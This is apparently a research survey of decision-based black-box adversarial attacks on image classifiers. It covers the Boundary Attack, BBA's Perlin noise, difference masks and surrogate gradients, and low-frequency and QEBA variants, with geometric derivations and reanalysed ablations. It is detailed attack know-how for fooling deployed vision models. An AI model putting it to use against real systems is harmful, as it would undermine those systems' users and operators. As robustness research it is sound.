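The attacker does not know the boundary normal. The variance rule can help find it if the classifier is most sensitive at the pixels where the current perturbation is large. CAB makes the same assumption when it treats the current noise as a measure of each pixel's sensitivity. The assumption is sound near the end of a successful attack, because at the adversarial point closest to the original, the perturbation is parallel to the boundary normal, so both are large at the same pixels. But by then hardly any useful sideways moves are left. Early in a run, the perturbation mostly reflects the starting image, and its size at a pixel may have nothing to do with the classifier.

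Later work by two of CAB's three authors treats a patch's noise and its sensitivity as separate quantities. Shi, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, studied networks that process an image as a grid of patches. They measured a patch's sensitivity by how far its noise could shrink before the network classified the image correctly again. In many patches, they could remove all the noise and the image stayed misclassified. Their attack, PAR, records noise and sensitivity in separate masks. It picks the patch with the most noise among those not yet marked as sensitive, deletes the noise there and submits the image to the network. If the label becomes correct, the attack restores the noise and marks the patch as sensitive. When no candidates remain, it halves the patch size and starts again. The noise in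 a heavily perturbed patch is thus often unnecessary, which contradicts the interpretation behind CAB's variance rule. Even so, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Attack with Customized Iteration and Sampling*, kept the link between current noise and variance.

An attacker can also learn the variances from the model's outputs. Dong and colleagues keep a decaying average of the successful proposals and raise a pixel's variance when this average is large there. The weights therefore depend on which changes have worked before rather than on where the two images differ. The learned variances still have no sign, so Li and colleagues' objection applies here too. The method also needs successful steps before it can adapt, whereas the difference mask is available from the first query.

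### Gradients from a surrogate model

Masks determine which pixels change, but not whether they become lighter or darker. A gradient gives both. The attacker can compute one only on a surrogate, such as a public network trained on the same kind of pictures. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, which suggests that the surrogate's gradient also contains some information about the target's boundary. Brunner and colleagues build it into the proposal as follows:

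1. Move the current image a small distance towards the original, so that it is no longer adversarial, and compute the surrogate's gradient there. For a targeted attack, this is the direction in which the evidence for the target class grows fastest.
2. Remove the part of the gradient that lies along the perturbation $p$. The gradient usually points away from the original, and following that part would only increase the distance.
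3. Rescale the result to length 1 and call it $\eta_{PG}$.
4. Mix it with the random proposal $\eta$, which also has length 1:

$$\eta_{biased} = (1-w)\,\eta + w\,\eta_{PG}.$$

5. Rescale the mixture to the length of the orthogonal step.

Step 1 makes a small move because the current image is already adversarial, and Brunner and colleagues found it helpful to compute the gradient from the other side of the boundary. This needs no extra queries, because all the gradient computations run on the attacker's own model. The random proposal can still be Perlin noise, with or without the mask.

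The weight $w$ controls how closely proposals align with the gradient. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so at $w = 0.5$ half of the proposal's squared length lies along the gradient, and the angle between them is about 45 degrees. At $w = 0.2$, the share is 6%. At $w = 1$, the random part disappears and the orthogonal step becomes an iteration of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps while keeping the image within a permitted distance of the original. Brunner and colleagues recommend a larger $w$ for a better surrogate, and found that values up to about 0.5 generally worked well.

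A pure transfer attack depends entirely on the surrogate. When Brunner and colleagues ran PGD on the surrogate they used for ImageNet, it fooled the target in 7% of cases within 500 queries and in only 9% after 15,000. If the surrogate's boundary is in the wrong place, further steps along its gradient do not correct the error. In the biased walk, the attacker still uses the target's labels to choose which steps to keep, so a poor surrogate means more queries but cannot make the attacker accept a bad step.

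How much a poor surrogate slows the walk depends on how its gradient is wrong. If the gradient is at right angles to the target's boundary normal and $w = 0.5$, the random part of the proposal keeps 71% of its usual length, and an orthogonal step gains 71% of the usual depth. This is the mild slowdown that Brunner and colleagues have in mind. A gradient that points towards the non-adversarial side is more harmful, because it pushes every proposal the wrong way. While all proposals fail, the image doesn't move and the gradient doesn't change, so only an unusually good random draw can outweigh it. BBA shortens the steps after repeated failures, but this doesn't change their direction. With a large $w$, such a walk can stall for a long time even though every direction remains possible in principle. Lowering $w$ after a run of failures would be an obvious safeguard.

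Brunner and colleagues acknowledge that at least some transferability is necessary and that a high $w$ with a useless gradient reduces efficiency. But their advice to match $w$ to the quality of the surrogate is hard to follow, because an attacker who sees only labels cannot measure that quality without using queries. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, similarly criticize BBA for setting the weight by trial and error and for having no good way to handle a surrogate gradient that is far from the true one. Their attack computes the weights from the target's responses. Xu and colleagues also use surrogate gradients in one version of their attack.

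Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, use surrogates without favouring one side of the boundary. They replace the Boundary Attack's random noise altogether. For each proposal, they pick one of several surrogates at random and draw a random number between −1 and 1 for each class. They then compute the gradient of the surrogate's class scores, weighted by these numbers:

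$$v = \frac{\nabla_x\,\big(u^{\top} g(x)\big)}{\big\|\nabla_x\,\big(u^{\top} g(x)\big)\big\|},$$

where $g(x)$ is the list of class scores and $u$ is the list of random numbers. Since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, so are $v$ and $-v$. A surrogate therefore cannot keep pushing the walk to the wrong side. The price is that proposals can only combine directions that change the surrogates' class scores, so the method does not cover the whole space as BBA's mixture does.

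This method assumes that image changes that alter one network's scores also alter another's. Tashiro and colleagues tested this with VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. They perturbed images and measured how widely the target's outputs varied. The average distance between outputs was 0.79 for their proposals and 0.07 for Gaussian noise. When they used untrained networks as surrogates, the proposals no longer produced varied outputs, so the effect depends on what the surrogate has learned.

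## Theory: when a biased proposal needs fewer queries

Guo et al. and Brunner et al. support their biases with intuition and experiments, but neither derives how many queries a bias should save. Geometry gives a rough answer if the decision boundary is flat near the current image. The calculations below are original except where cited.

### One step at a flat boundary

Let $n$ now denote the unit normal to the boundary, pointing to the adversarial side, and let $d$ be the number of values in the image. Let $h$ be the shortest distance from the original to the boundary, which is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. The current image lies on the boundary at distance $D = Rh$ from the original, so at $R = 20$ the perturbation is 20 times as long as it needs to be.

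An orthogonal step of length $\delta D$ with alignment $a$ changes the depth of the image by $\delta D a$. The 50% pass rate of short orthogonal steps holds for any symmetric proposal distribution, including white noise. A distribution is symmetric if every pattern is as likely as its negative. The DCT block is symmetric, and so is Perlin noise if its list of gradients includes the opposite of each entry. A symmetric bias therefore cannot raise the pass rate of short orthogonal steps, but it helps because the steps that pass gain more depth, which permits a longer source step.

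For small steps, the new image is still adversarial if

$$\epsilon \le \delta a R - \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

The first term is the depth gained, converted into a source step. Far from the original, the line towards it meets the boundary at a shallow angle, so a source step of length $\epsilon D$ uses only $\epsilon D / R$ of depth. The second term is the loss from projecting the image back onto the sphere, which pulls it slightly inwards.

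This effect explains why Guo and colleagues could remark that a low-frequency step "succeeds more often" than an unbiased one, which seems to contradict the 50% rule. Their step of $\delta = 0.2$ is not short. Even without a source step, it succeeds only if its alignment $a$ exceeds $\delta/2R$, which is 0.01 at $R = 10$. White noise on a 224 × 224 image has a typical alignment of 0.0026 and reaches 0.01 about once in 19,000 draws. A proposal with four times that alignment reaches it about once in six draws. The threshold also rises as $R$ falls, so a walk with a fixed $\delta$ eventually stalls, and does so sooner if its proposals are poorly aligned.

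For a direction with known alignment, the best sideways length is $\delta = aR$, and the distance then shrinks by the fraction $a^2R^2/2$. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) derive the exact version in *SurFree*, an attack that draws one random direction at a time and searches the plane containing that direction, the original image and the current image. If the boundary is flat, the distance can shrink by at most the fraction $1 - \cos\psi$, where $\tan\psi = aR$ in the notation used here. The attacker does not know $\psi$, so SurFree tries several angles on both sides and uses binary search to refine the first one that works.

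The possible reduction per step scales with the square of the alignment because a better direction gains more depth per unit of length and is also worth following further. If alignment rises fourfold, the possible reduction rises 16-fold. If the attacker keeps $\delta$ short instead of taking a longer step, the reduction rises only about fourfold.

The Boundary Attack has to fix both lengths before the alignment of a draw is known. If alignments follow a bell-shaped distribution with mean zero, progress per query is greatest when $\epsilon = \delta^2/2$, and about 12% of proposals then succeed. The distance shrinks by a fraction of about $0.083\,R^2\,\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ per query, where $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$ is the mean squared alignment. The number of queries needed to reach a given distance is therefore inversely proportional to $\mathbb{E}[a^2]$, as long as that distance is well above the minimum.

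Some settings that attackers found by trial fit this rule. For $\delta = 0.05$, the best source step is 0.00125, and Brunner and colleagues start with 0.002. The original attack starts both the source step and the sideways step at 0.01, which makes the source step 200 times too long for the sideways step, although the attack adjusts them later. Brunner and colleagues found that with their values, proposals succeeded more often and the walk got stuck less.

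They also report that the unbiased walk often failed 50 times in a row, while the walk with Perlin noise very rarely did. The flat boundary also explains this, if their rule shrinks both steps in proportion after each failure. A proposal then needs an alignment of at least $0.04/R$, or 0.004 at $R = 10$, however short the steps become. On their 299 × 299 images, the typical alignment of white noise is 0.0019, so about 2% of proposals succeed and a run of 50 failures is common. With four times the alignment, about 30% succeed and such a run almost never occurs.

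### The mean squared alignment of a biased proposal

Let the proposals have mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, which records how strongly each value varies and which values vary together. The depth gained by a proposal $\eta$ is $n \cdot \eta$, whose mean square is $n^\top S n$. The mean squared length of a proposal is the trace of $S$, the sum of the variances. Dividing one by the other gives

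$$\mathbb{E}[a^2] \approx \frac{n^\top S\, n}{\operatorname{trace}(S)}.$$

The formula is exact if all proposals have the same length. It is accurate in high dimensions as long as no small group of directions holds most of the variance. Making the proposal orthogonal to the current perturbation removes only one of thousands of directions, so it hardly affects the formula except near the end of a run, when the perturbation and the normal are almost parallel.

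White noise has the same variance in every direction, so its mean squared alignment is $1/d$. For noise spread evenly over a subspace of $m$ dimensions, such as a DCT block, let $\gamma$ be the captured share, the fraction of the normal's squared length that lies inside the subspace. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2] = \frac{\gamma}{m}, \qquad\text{which exceeds } \frac{1}{d} \text{ exactly when } \gamma > \frac{m}{d}.$$

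This is the break-even condition for any restriction. A block with 1/64 of the dimensions speeds up the walk if it captures more than 1/64 of the normal, so it can miss most of the normal and still give a large speedup.

*Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) contains a similar formula. Its attack is score-based and estimates the gradient from small changes in the model's loss along random directions. These directions have a covariance matrix $C$ with trace 1, which is $1/d$ times the identity matrix for unbiased sampling. With a single random direction, the paper's theorem reduces to an expected squared error of $\|\nabla f\|^2 (1 - n^\top C n)$, where $\nabla f$ is the true gradient and $n$ its direction. The mean squared alignment $n^\top C n$ is thus the fraction of the gradient's squared norm that one query recovers on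 average.

In *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021) prove that for smooth convex functions, if the expected squared cosine between the search direction and the gradient never falls below $b$, the error remaining after $T$ steps is at most proportional to $1/(bT)$. Doubling $b$ therefore halves the number of steps the bound requires to reach a given error. The proof does not cover the Boundary Attack, because it assumes a search that can read function values, which a label-only attacker cannot do, and because a neural network's loss is not convex. Its agreement with the flat-boundary estimate is still reassuring, since the two arguments share little except the geometry.

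For decision-based attacks, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, prove a closely related result. QEBA estimates the boundary normal by submitting $B$ small random perturbations of a boundary image. It adds those that stay adversarial, subtracts the others, and moves along the average. If the perturbations are tiny, mutually orthogonal and confined to an $m$-dimensional subspace, the expected cosine between the estimate and the true normal is

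$$c_m\sqrt{\frac{\gamma B}{m}},$$

where $c_m$ is a constant between $2/\pi$ and 1. The ratio $\gamma/m$ again decides how much a query is worth.

Li, Xu and colleagues also report a captured share of 0.25 in a subspace with 1/16 of the dimensions. That is four times the break-even value, so alignment should double. For $B = 100$, their formula gives a cosine of 0.02 in the full space and 0.04 in the subspace. They report about 0.06 for the subspace, but the formula gives that value only if the captured share is larger than 0.25.

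### Shrinking the space at random

Under the break-even condition, the smaller number of dimensions is not enough to explain the speed-up. A subspace chosen at random captures a share $\gamma = m/d$ on average, so $\gamma/m = 1/d$, the same as for white noise in the full space. The papers on biased walks still credit the speed-up partly to the smaller number of dimensions. Brunner and colleagues, for example, write that the mask makes the attack more efficient because it reduces the search space.

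A random restriction does cost something, however. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the smallest perturbation that changes a classifier's label when the perturbation has to lie in a given subspace. Let $r^*$ be the smallest perturbation overall and $r_V^*$ the smallest one within a random $m$-dimensional subspace $V$. For a classifier with flat boundaries they prove that, with high probability,

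$$\|r_V^*\| \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\;\|r^*\|.$$

The upper and lower bounds are close once $m$ reaches a few hundred, so a random subspace with 1/64 of the dimensions makes the smallest perturbation eight times as long. The attack is no faster, and its final result is much worse.

The theorem extends to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. Fawzi and colleagues checked it on four real networks, with 1,000 images each. They divided the measured increase by $\sqrt{d/m}$, so a perfect prediction would give 1. The averages were between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces down to 1/100 of the dimensions. For VGG-19, a large ImageNet network, the average was 1.03 with 1/64 of the dimensions.

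A subspace also needs more than visible structure to do better than random directions. In another demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues built a subspace from shifted and resized copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", with $d/m = 228$. They found a perturbation in it that changed the label without being noticeable, and took this as a sign that the theorem roughly holds for such a subspace too. The expected factor is $\sqrt{228} \approx 15$, as for random directions. The theorem's rough success here suggests that the text's structure has little to do with what the network responds to.

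The low-frequency block therefore has to capture more of the normal than a random block of equal size. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) supports this with experiments that vary the frequency band, and attributes the gain to the low frequencies rather than to the smaller space.

### Speed against reach

A useful restriction can also lengthen the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary. Within a subspace, the shortest path to the boundary follows the projection of $n$ onto that subspace, which has a cosine of $\sqrt{\gamma}$ with $n$. The smallest perturbation within the subspace therefore has length $h/\sqrt{\gamma}$, as the proof by Fawzi and colleagues also shows for any subspace. A restriction multiplies the squared alignment by $\gamma d/m$ and the smallest reachable perturbation by $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$.

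The DCT block at $r = 1/8$ spans $m = 2{,}352$ of the $d = 150{,}528$ dimensions. If it captures a quarter of the normal, the mean squared alignment rises from $1/150{,}528$ to $0.25/2{,}352$, a factor of 16, and the typical alignment rises from 0.0026 to 0.0103, a factor of 4. The smallest reachable perturbation also doubles. The quarter is illustrative, and Guo and colleagues' gradient-based results suggest a somewhat larger share.

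The progress rate above also gives the whole course of an idealised walk. For a start far from the original, one query per proposal and step lengths tuned to every distance, the distance after $t$ queries is approximately

$$D(t) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\gamma}}\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - e^{-t/(6m)}}}.$$

The unbiased walk has $\gamma = 1$ and $m = d$. In multiples of the smallest perturbation $h$, the two walks compare as follows:

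| Queries | Unbiased walk | Low-frequency walk ($\gamma = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.1 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Early on, the low-frequency walk is about a quarter as far from the original image as the unbiased walk after the same number of queries, and it needs about a sixteenth of the queries to reach the same distance. The unbiased walk overtakes it after roughly 260,000 queries. Few attackers can make that many, so for most of them the limit on how close the low-frequency walk can get is a theoretical concern. It matters to researchers who use the attack to measure a model's robustness, because the restricted walk would make the model look twice as robust as it is.

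Maho and colleagues describe the same trade-off: a subspace raises the final distortion but helps when queries are few. Cheng, Wu and Zhu object to restrictions more firmly, since a search confined to a subspace cannot converge to the true optimum. Mixing in some white noise would meet this objection and keep most of the benefit. If 10% of the variance is white noise and 90% comes from the block in the example, the proposal can point in any direction, and its squared alignment is still 14.5 times that of an unbiased proposal. An attacker could also start with a small block and enlarge it once progress slows.

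The formula is only a rough guide to real query counts. It predicts that the unbiased walk comes within about 20% of the optimum after a million queries, which fits the 1.2 million that Brendel and colleagues used. But it also predicts that the low-frequency block will reduce queries 16-fold, while the medians that Guo and colleagues report, 4,020 and 1,128 queries, differ by a factor of 3.6. Real attacks do not use ideal step lengths, and a median over successful runs leaves out the images on which the unbiased walk was slowest. The boundary also may not be flat far from the original image.

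### When the difference mask helps

The general formula also covers the difference mask. With white noise, masked proposals have the variances $p_i^2$, where $p$ is the current perturbation, so

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2] \approx \frac{\sum_i n_i^2\, p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{1}{d} + \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(n_i^2,\, p_i^2)}{\operatorname{mean}(p_i^2)}.$$

This covariance is taken over the values of the image. The mask beats white noise if the classifier tends to be more sensitive where the two pictures differ more. It gives no advantage if sensitivity and difference are unrelated, and it slows the walk if the classifier responds mostly to regions where the pictures already match.

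Suppose an animal covers a quarter of the image and accounts for 80% of the squared perturbation, and that sensitivity and difference are unrelated within the animal and within the background. If the animal accounts for half of the normal's squared length, the mask multiplies the squared alignment by 1.73. If it accounts for a quarter, in proportion to its area, the factor is exactly 1. If it accounts for a tenth, the factor falls to 0.56, and the masked walk needs almost twice as many queries as the unmasked one.

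Brunner and colleagues report that the mask worked especially well in a targeted run from a retriever to a snowplough, and attribute this to the similar backgrounds. Similar backgrounds concentrate the perturbation in a small area, which increases both the possible gain and the possible loss from the mask. Whether the mask helps or hurts depends on where the normal lies, which the backgrounds do not determine.

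The same formula covers a mask on top of smooth noise. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the smooth noise and every value has variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2] \approx \frac{(M \odot n)^\top\, \Sigma\, (M \odot n)}{\|p\|^2},$$

where $M = |p|$ is the mask. The quantity that needs to be smooth is now the normal multiplied by the mask, not the normal itself. The gains from the two biases therefore need not multiply, although a smooth mask around a sensitive object can preserve the benefit of smooth noise.

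### What a surrogate gradient should be worth

The surrogate bias is not symmetric, so it can lift the pass rate of short steps above one half or push it below. In BBA's mixture with weight $w$, the cosine between the proposal and the surrogate direction is

$$\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}}.$$

At $w = 0.5$ this is $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. If the surrogate direction has a cosine $\alpha$ with the true normal, it contributes an alignment of $0.71\alpha$ to every proposal. The table assumes $\alpha = 0.05$ and images of 299 × 299 pixels, for which the typical alignment of white noise is 0.0019:

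| Weight $w$ | Cosine with the surrogate direction | Alignment from the surrogate | Relative to white noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0026 | 1.4 times |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.0055 | 2.9 times |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.012 | 6.3 times |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.035 | 18 times |

A surrogate direction with a cosine of 0.05 is 87 degrees away from the true normal, which is poor alignment by ordinary standards but far better than chance in 268,203 dimensions. Cheng, Dong and colleagues derive optimal weights that also support using such a weak surrogate. With 50 queries per gradient estimate on images of this size, their formula puts all the weight on the surrogate's gradient once its cosine exceeds about 0.02. In the attack by Ma and colleagues, the accuracy of the estimate also depends on each prior's cosine with the true gradient.

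Yet Brunner and colleagues measured only a small benefit from the surrogate on ImageNet. They suspect that the surrogate was too weak, which may be true. But even a weak surrogate should help a great deal at first, so either its cosine must have been close to zero or something else must have cancelled the gain.

One possibility is that the direction gets used up. Suppose both models have flat boundaries, so that the surrogate's gradient never changes. Following it lets the walk explore a single plane, in which the smallest adversarial perturbation has length

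$$\frac{h}{\sqrt{1/R^2 + \alpha^2}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, a walk that starts at $R = 60$ can quickly reach about $R = 19$, but one that starts at $R = 10$ only gets to $8.9$. Past that point, the surrogate direction leads to the non-adversarial side, even though its sign was right at first. BBA keeps adding it with the same weight, and the random part has to compensate. A real surrogate is curved and supplies a new gradient at each position, so it can stay useful for longer.

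Cheng, Dong and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They tracked the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the true one, and found that both the cosine and the best weight fell as the attack went on. Their mixing parameter is the squared cosine between the proposal and the surrogate gradient, so their fixed setting of 0.5 corresponds to $w = 0.5$ in BBA. Against Inception-v3, attacks needed an average of 1,309 queries without a surrogate, 1,119 with the fixed setting and 745 with an adaptive weight. When the random directions were already smooth, the averages were 910, 1,047 and 649, so the fixed weight was worse than no surrogate. These attacks estimate gradients from scores and do not walk along a boundary, but choosing how far to trust the surrogate is the same problem in both cases.

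The sign can also be wrong from the start. At $w = 0.5$, only about one short step in 200 passes if the cosine is −0.005, which is a tenth of the size of the helpful cosine in the table. An attacker with access to scores can avoid the problem by measuring the slope along the surrogate direction, which takes one query per step. Cheng, Wu and Zhu prove that with this measurement, a prior never lowers the guaranteed rate per step below that of random search. A label-only attacker cannot measure the slope, but could test the direction and its reverse, as SurFree does with its random directions.

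Uneven transfer would make the surrogate's average benefit small. If the surrogate helps greatly only on the 9% or so of images where the pure transfer attack worked, and has little effect or does some harm on the rest, the overall success rate rises by only a few percentage points. In one of Brunner and colleagues' example runs, from a black stork to a cello, the final perturbation was larger with the surrogate as the only bias than with no bias.

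Curvature is another possible explanation, since a gradient computed at one point may not describe the boundary a full step away. Brunner and colleagues do not report the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the normal to the target's boundary, so we cannot distinguish these explanations from their success rates. Anyone with full access to the target network could measure this cosine at every step of a run.

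### Where the boundary is not flat

A boundary with radius of curvature $\rho$ departs from its tangent plane by about $\ell^2/2\rho$ over a sideways step of length $\ell$. A step with alignment $a$ gains a depth of $a\ell$, so if the boundary curves in the direction that reduces this depth, there is a net gain only when $\ell < 2a\rho$. This limit is $\rho/194$ for white noise on a 224 × 224 image and $\rho/49$ for the low-frequency proposals in the worked example. Better alignment therefore increases the depth gained by a step of a given length and allows longer steps before curvature cancels the gain.

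The lower bound in QEBA's theorem has the same property. It includes a penalty for curvature and becomes useless once the gradient changes too much over the length of a test perturbation. The change it tolerates is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so it is four times as large in a subspace with 1/16 of the dimensions.

It is hard to measure how flat real boundaries are. The curved version of Fawzi and colleagues' theorem requires a radius of at least about $5d/m$ times the smallest perturbation, or $320h$ when $m/d = 1/64$. With that radius, white noise could take steps of up to $1.6h$ and the low-frequency proposals steps of up to $6.6h$. At $R = 20$, the best lengths for a typical draw are about $1h$ and $4h$, so both are within these limits. Fawzi and colleagues considered it too difficult to estimate the curvature in all dimensions. They instead plotted two-dimensional sections of the boundaries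 of three networks and found them nearly flat, except at junctions where the regions of different classes meet.

Junctions are a particular problem for targeted attacks because the target class can border many others. Brunner and colleagues picture the adversarial region as a cone that the walk follows towards the original. In a narrow cone, a sideways step can leave the region in either direction, so fewer than half of even fairly short steps stay inside it. Brendel and colleagues expect the boundary to become flatter as the walk approaches the original. The flat-boundary estimates should therefore be least reliable at the start of a targeted run, when an attacker with 1,000 queries uses most of them.

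## Ablation studies: how many queries each prior saves

An ablation study switches parts of a method on and off to measure how much each contributes. Both groups that introduced biased walks ran one against undefended ImageNet networks. Their results date from 2018 and 2019.

### The three biases of BBA

Brunner and colleagues ran targeted attacks against Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images. Each run started from the closest target-class image, with an L2 limit of 25.89 and 15,000 queries. They tested all eight combinations of Perlin noise, mask and surrogate gradient. The table shows each bias alone, Perlin noise with the mask, and all three together.

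| Bias | Success after 15,000 queries | Queries to reach 33% success (interpolated) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 15,000 |
| Surrogate | 38% | about 12,500 |
| Mask | 44% | about 9,400 |
| Perlin noise | 57% | about 5,600 |
| Perlin noise and mask | 80% | about 3,500 |
| All three | 85% | about 3,000 |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published success rates. A success rate of 33% is the natural level for comparing the variants because all of them reached it. The usual summary, the median number of queries until success, can't be used to compare them with the unbiased walk. The median was 5,485 with Perlin noise and the mask, but the unbiased walk succeeded on only a third of the images, so its median lies beyond the query budget. The same is true of the mask alone and the surrogate alone.

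With Perlin noise and the mask, for example, the attack had succeeded on 25% of images after 2,500 queries and on 46% after 5,000. A straight line between these points crosses 33% at

$$2{,}500 + \frac{33-25}{46-25} \times 2{,}500 \approx 3{,}450 \text{ queries}.$$

The unbiased walk needed 15,000 queries to reach the 33% mark, 4.3 times as many as Perlin noise with the mask. The same calculation gives a saving of 2.7 times for Perlin noise alone, 1.6 for the mask, 1.2 for the surrogate and about 5 for all three combined. These figures are approximate. Perlin noise with the mask reached the 33% mark somewhere between 2,500 and 5,000 queries, so the true saving is between 3 and 6 times. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale of queries gives 4.6 instead of 4.3.

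The surrogate saves the fewest queries, although it requires the most from the attacker, who has to obtain a second model and compute its gradient during the walk. Perlin noise and the mask need only a few lines of code. This ranking may not hold for better surrogates. The one used here fooled the target directly in only 9% of cases, and a stronger one helped far more in the competition that Brunner and colleagues entered.

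### Whether the biases interfere

Brunner and colleagues conclude that the biases do not interfere with one another, and the query counts support this for Perlin noise and the mask. If two biases work independently, their savings should multiply, and 2.7 × 1.6 is about 4.3, which matches the measured saving from using both. Geometry alone did not guarantee this, because a rough mask can make smooth noise less smooth. The mask is built from the difference between two photographs, which is apparently smooth enough for the noise to keep its advantage.

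Perlin noise adds 24 percentage points to the success rate and the mask adds 11, but together they add 47. Most of this extra gain comes from the shape of the success curve, not from the two biases reinforcing each other. With both biases on, doubling the queries from 500 to 1,000 raises success by 5 points, while doubling them from 5,000 to 10,000 raises it by 26. A second speed-up can therefore add more points than the first, even if both save the same proportion of queries.

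The savings also depend on the success level. Perlin noise alone needs all 15,000 queries to reach 57% success, and adding the mask cuts this to about 7,100. At that level the mask saves a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.6 at 33%. Similarly, adding Perlin noise to the mask saves a factor of just over 3 at 44%, compared with 2.7 for Perlin noise alone at 33%. The biases thus seem to help more on images that take longer to attack.

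The surrogate's benefit is less clear. After 10,000 queries, the attack with Perlin noise and the mask had succeeded on 72% of images, but on only 69% with the surrogate added. After 15,000 queries, it had succeeded on 80% without the surrogate and 85% with it. Adding the surrogate reduces the queries needed for a 33% success rate by about 13%, increases those needed for 69% by about 6%, and reduces those needed for 80% by about 10%.

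The 3-point deficit may be due to chance, but the final 5-point lead is probably real. If the two sets of runs were independent, the deficit would be about 1.5 standard errors and the lead nearly 3. It is still odd that the lead appeared so late. Between 10,000 and 15,000 queries, the version with the surrogate gained 16 points and the version without it gained 8. If the walk gradually used up the surrogate direction, the benefit would be largest near the start.

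Individual images vary far more than the averages. Brunner and colleagues published three example runs with all eight combinations, and the final L2 distances after 15,000 iterations were:

| Bias | Snowplough (target: retriever) | Goose (target: lipstick) | Cello (target: black stork) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.10 | 42.36 | 47.36 |
| Surrogate | 21.73 | 40.51 | 57.74 |
| Mask | 13.19 | 42.69 | 40.10 |
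| Mask and surrogate | 12.40 | 41.69 | 41.84 |
| Perlin noise | 20.40 | 34.92 | 12.20 |
| Perlin noise and surrogate | 17.89 | 35.19 | 11.46 |
| Perlin noise and mask | 8.79 | 12.37 | 8.56 |
| All three | 8.28 | 10.54 | 5.90 |

For each bias, the table has twelve pairs of runs that differ only in whether that bias is used. Adding Perlin noise shortened the perturbation in all twelve pairs. The mask lengthened it slightly in two, both on the goose. The surrogate lengthened it in three, including by 22% on the cello with no other bias active.

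The goose image is the clearest case where the two biases' savings are not independent. The mask alone had almost no effect and Perlin noise alone shortened the perturbation by 18%, but together they shortened it by 71%, far more than their separate effects would predict. Each entry comes from one random walk on an image picked for illustration, so small differences, such as 34.92 against 35.19, mean little.

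Besides objecting to how BBA weights the surrogate, Ma and colleagues write that attacks combining a surrogate with label queries often perform poorly. The ablation supports this for the surrogate on its own, which raised success by only 5 points, but not for BBA as a whole, which gets nearly all of its advantage from the two biases that need no surrogate.

### Low frequencies and the saved query

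Guo and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, also with 1,000 images, and allowed 30,000 queries per attack. LF-BA and the unbiased walk both began with a ten-step binary search between the random starting image and the original, to find a point near the boundary. Among runs that reached a mean squared error below 0.001, LF-BA needed a median of 1,128 queries and the unbiased walk 4,020, or 3.6 times as many.

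The gap was wider at a stricter distance. LF-BA took 2,926 queries on average to reach an average L2 distance of 6.98, while the unbiased walk took 14,217, or 4.9 times as many. Guo and colleagues also report that LF-BA needed fewer than 3,000 queries to match the average squared error that the unbiased walk reached after 30,000. They base their claim of an order-of-magnitude improvement on this result.

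The last two comparisons both place LF-BA at just under 3,000 queries, but place the unbiased walk at either 14,217 or 30,000. The difference probably comes from a minority of difficult images. Squaring the errors gives extra weight to images on which the perturbation is still large, and the unbiased walk has many of these, since its query counts were spread over the whole permitted range. The medians are the right measure for an attacker who needs to fool the model on most images, but they understate the benefit of low frequencies for one who needs to fool it on every image.

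None of these ratios isolates the effect of frequency, because LF-BA makes one query per iteration and the unbiased walk two. The median of 4,020 queries therefore corresponds to only about 2,010 iterations. Counting iterations instead of queries removes this advantage:

| Comparison | Saving in queries | Saving in iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Median, squared error below 0.001 | 3.6 times | 1.8 times |
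| Average, L2 distance of 6.98 | 4.9 times | 2.4 times |
| Same average squared error as the unbiased walk after 30,000 queries | more than 10 times | more than 5 times |

For a typical image, then, dropping the second query contributes slightly more than changing the noise, and an unbiased walk could drop that query too. BBA's step rule uses the number of consecutive failures, so it doesn't need a separate test of the orthogonal step, with or without biases. The BBA ablation therefore doesn't credit the biases with this saving.

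The baseline may also have used more queries than necessary. In the original description by Brendel and colleagues, the attacker tests the source step only if the orthogonal step has succeeded. With half the orthogonal steps failing, an iteration would take 1.5 queries on average instead of two. The unbiased median would then be about 3,000 queries, and LF-BA would reduce it by a factor of 2.7.

Another possible explanation is LF-BA's longer orthogonal step. An early version of Guo and colleagues' paper includes a comparison that helps here, with all attacks running for 4,000 iterations on the undefended network:

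| Attack | Average squared error after 4,000 iterations |
|---|---|
| Unbiased, $\delta = 0.01$ | $1.79 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Unbiased, $\delta = 0.2$ | $2.21 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| Low-frequency, $\delta = 0.2$ | $5.27 \times 10^{-4}$ |

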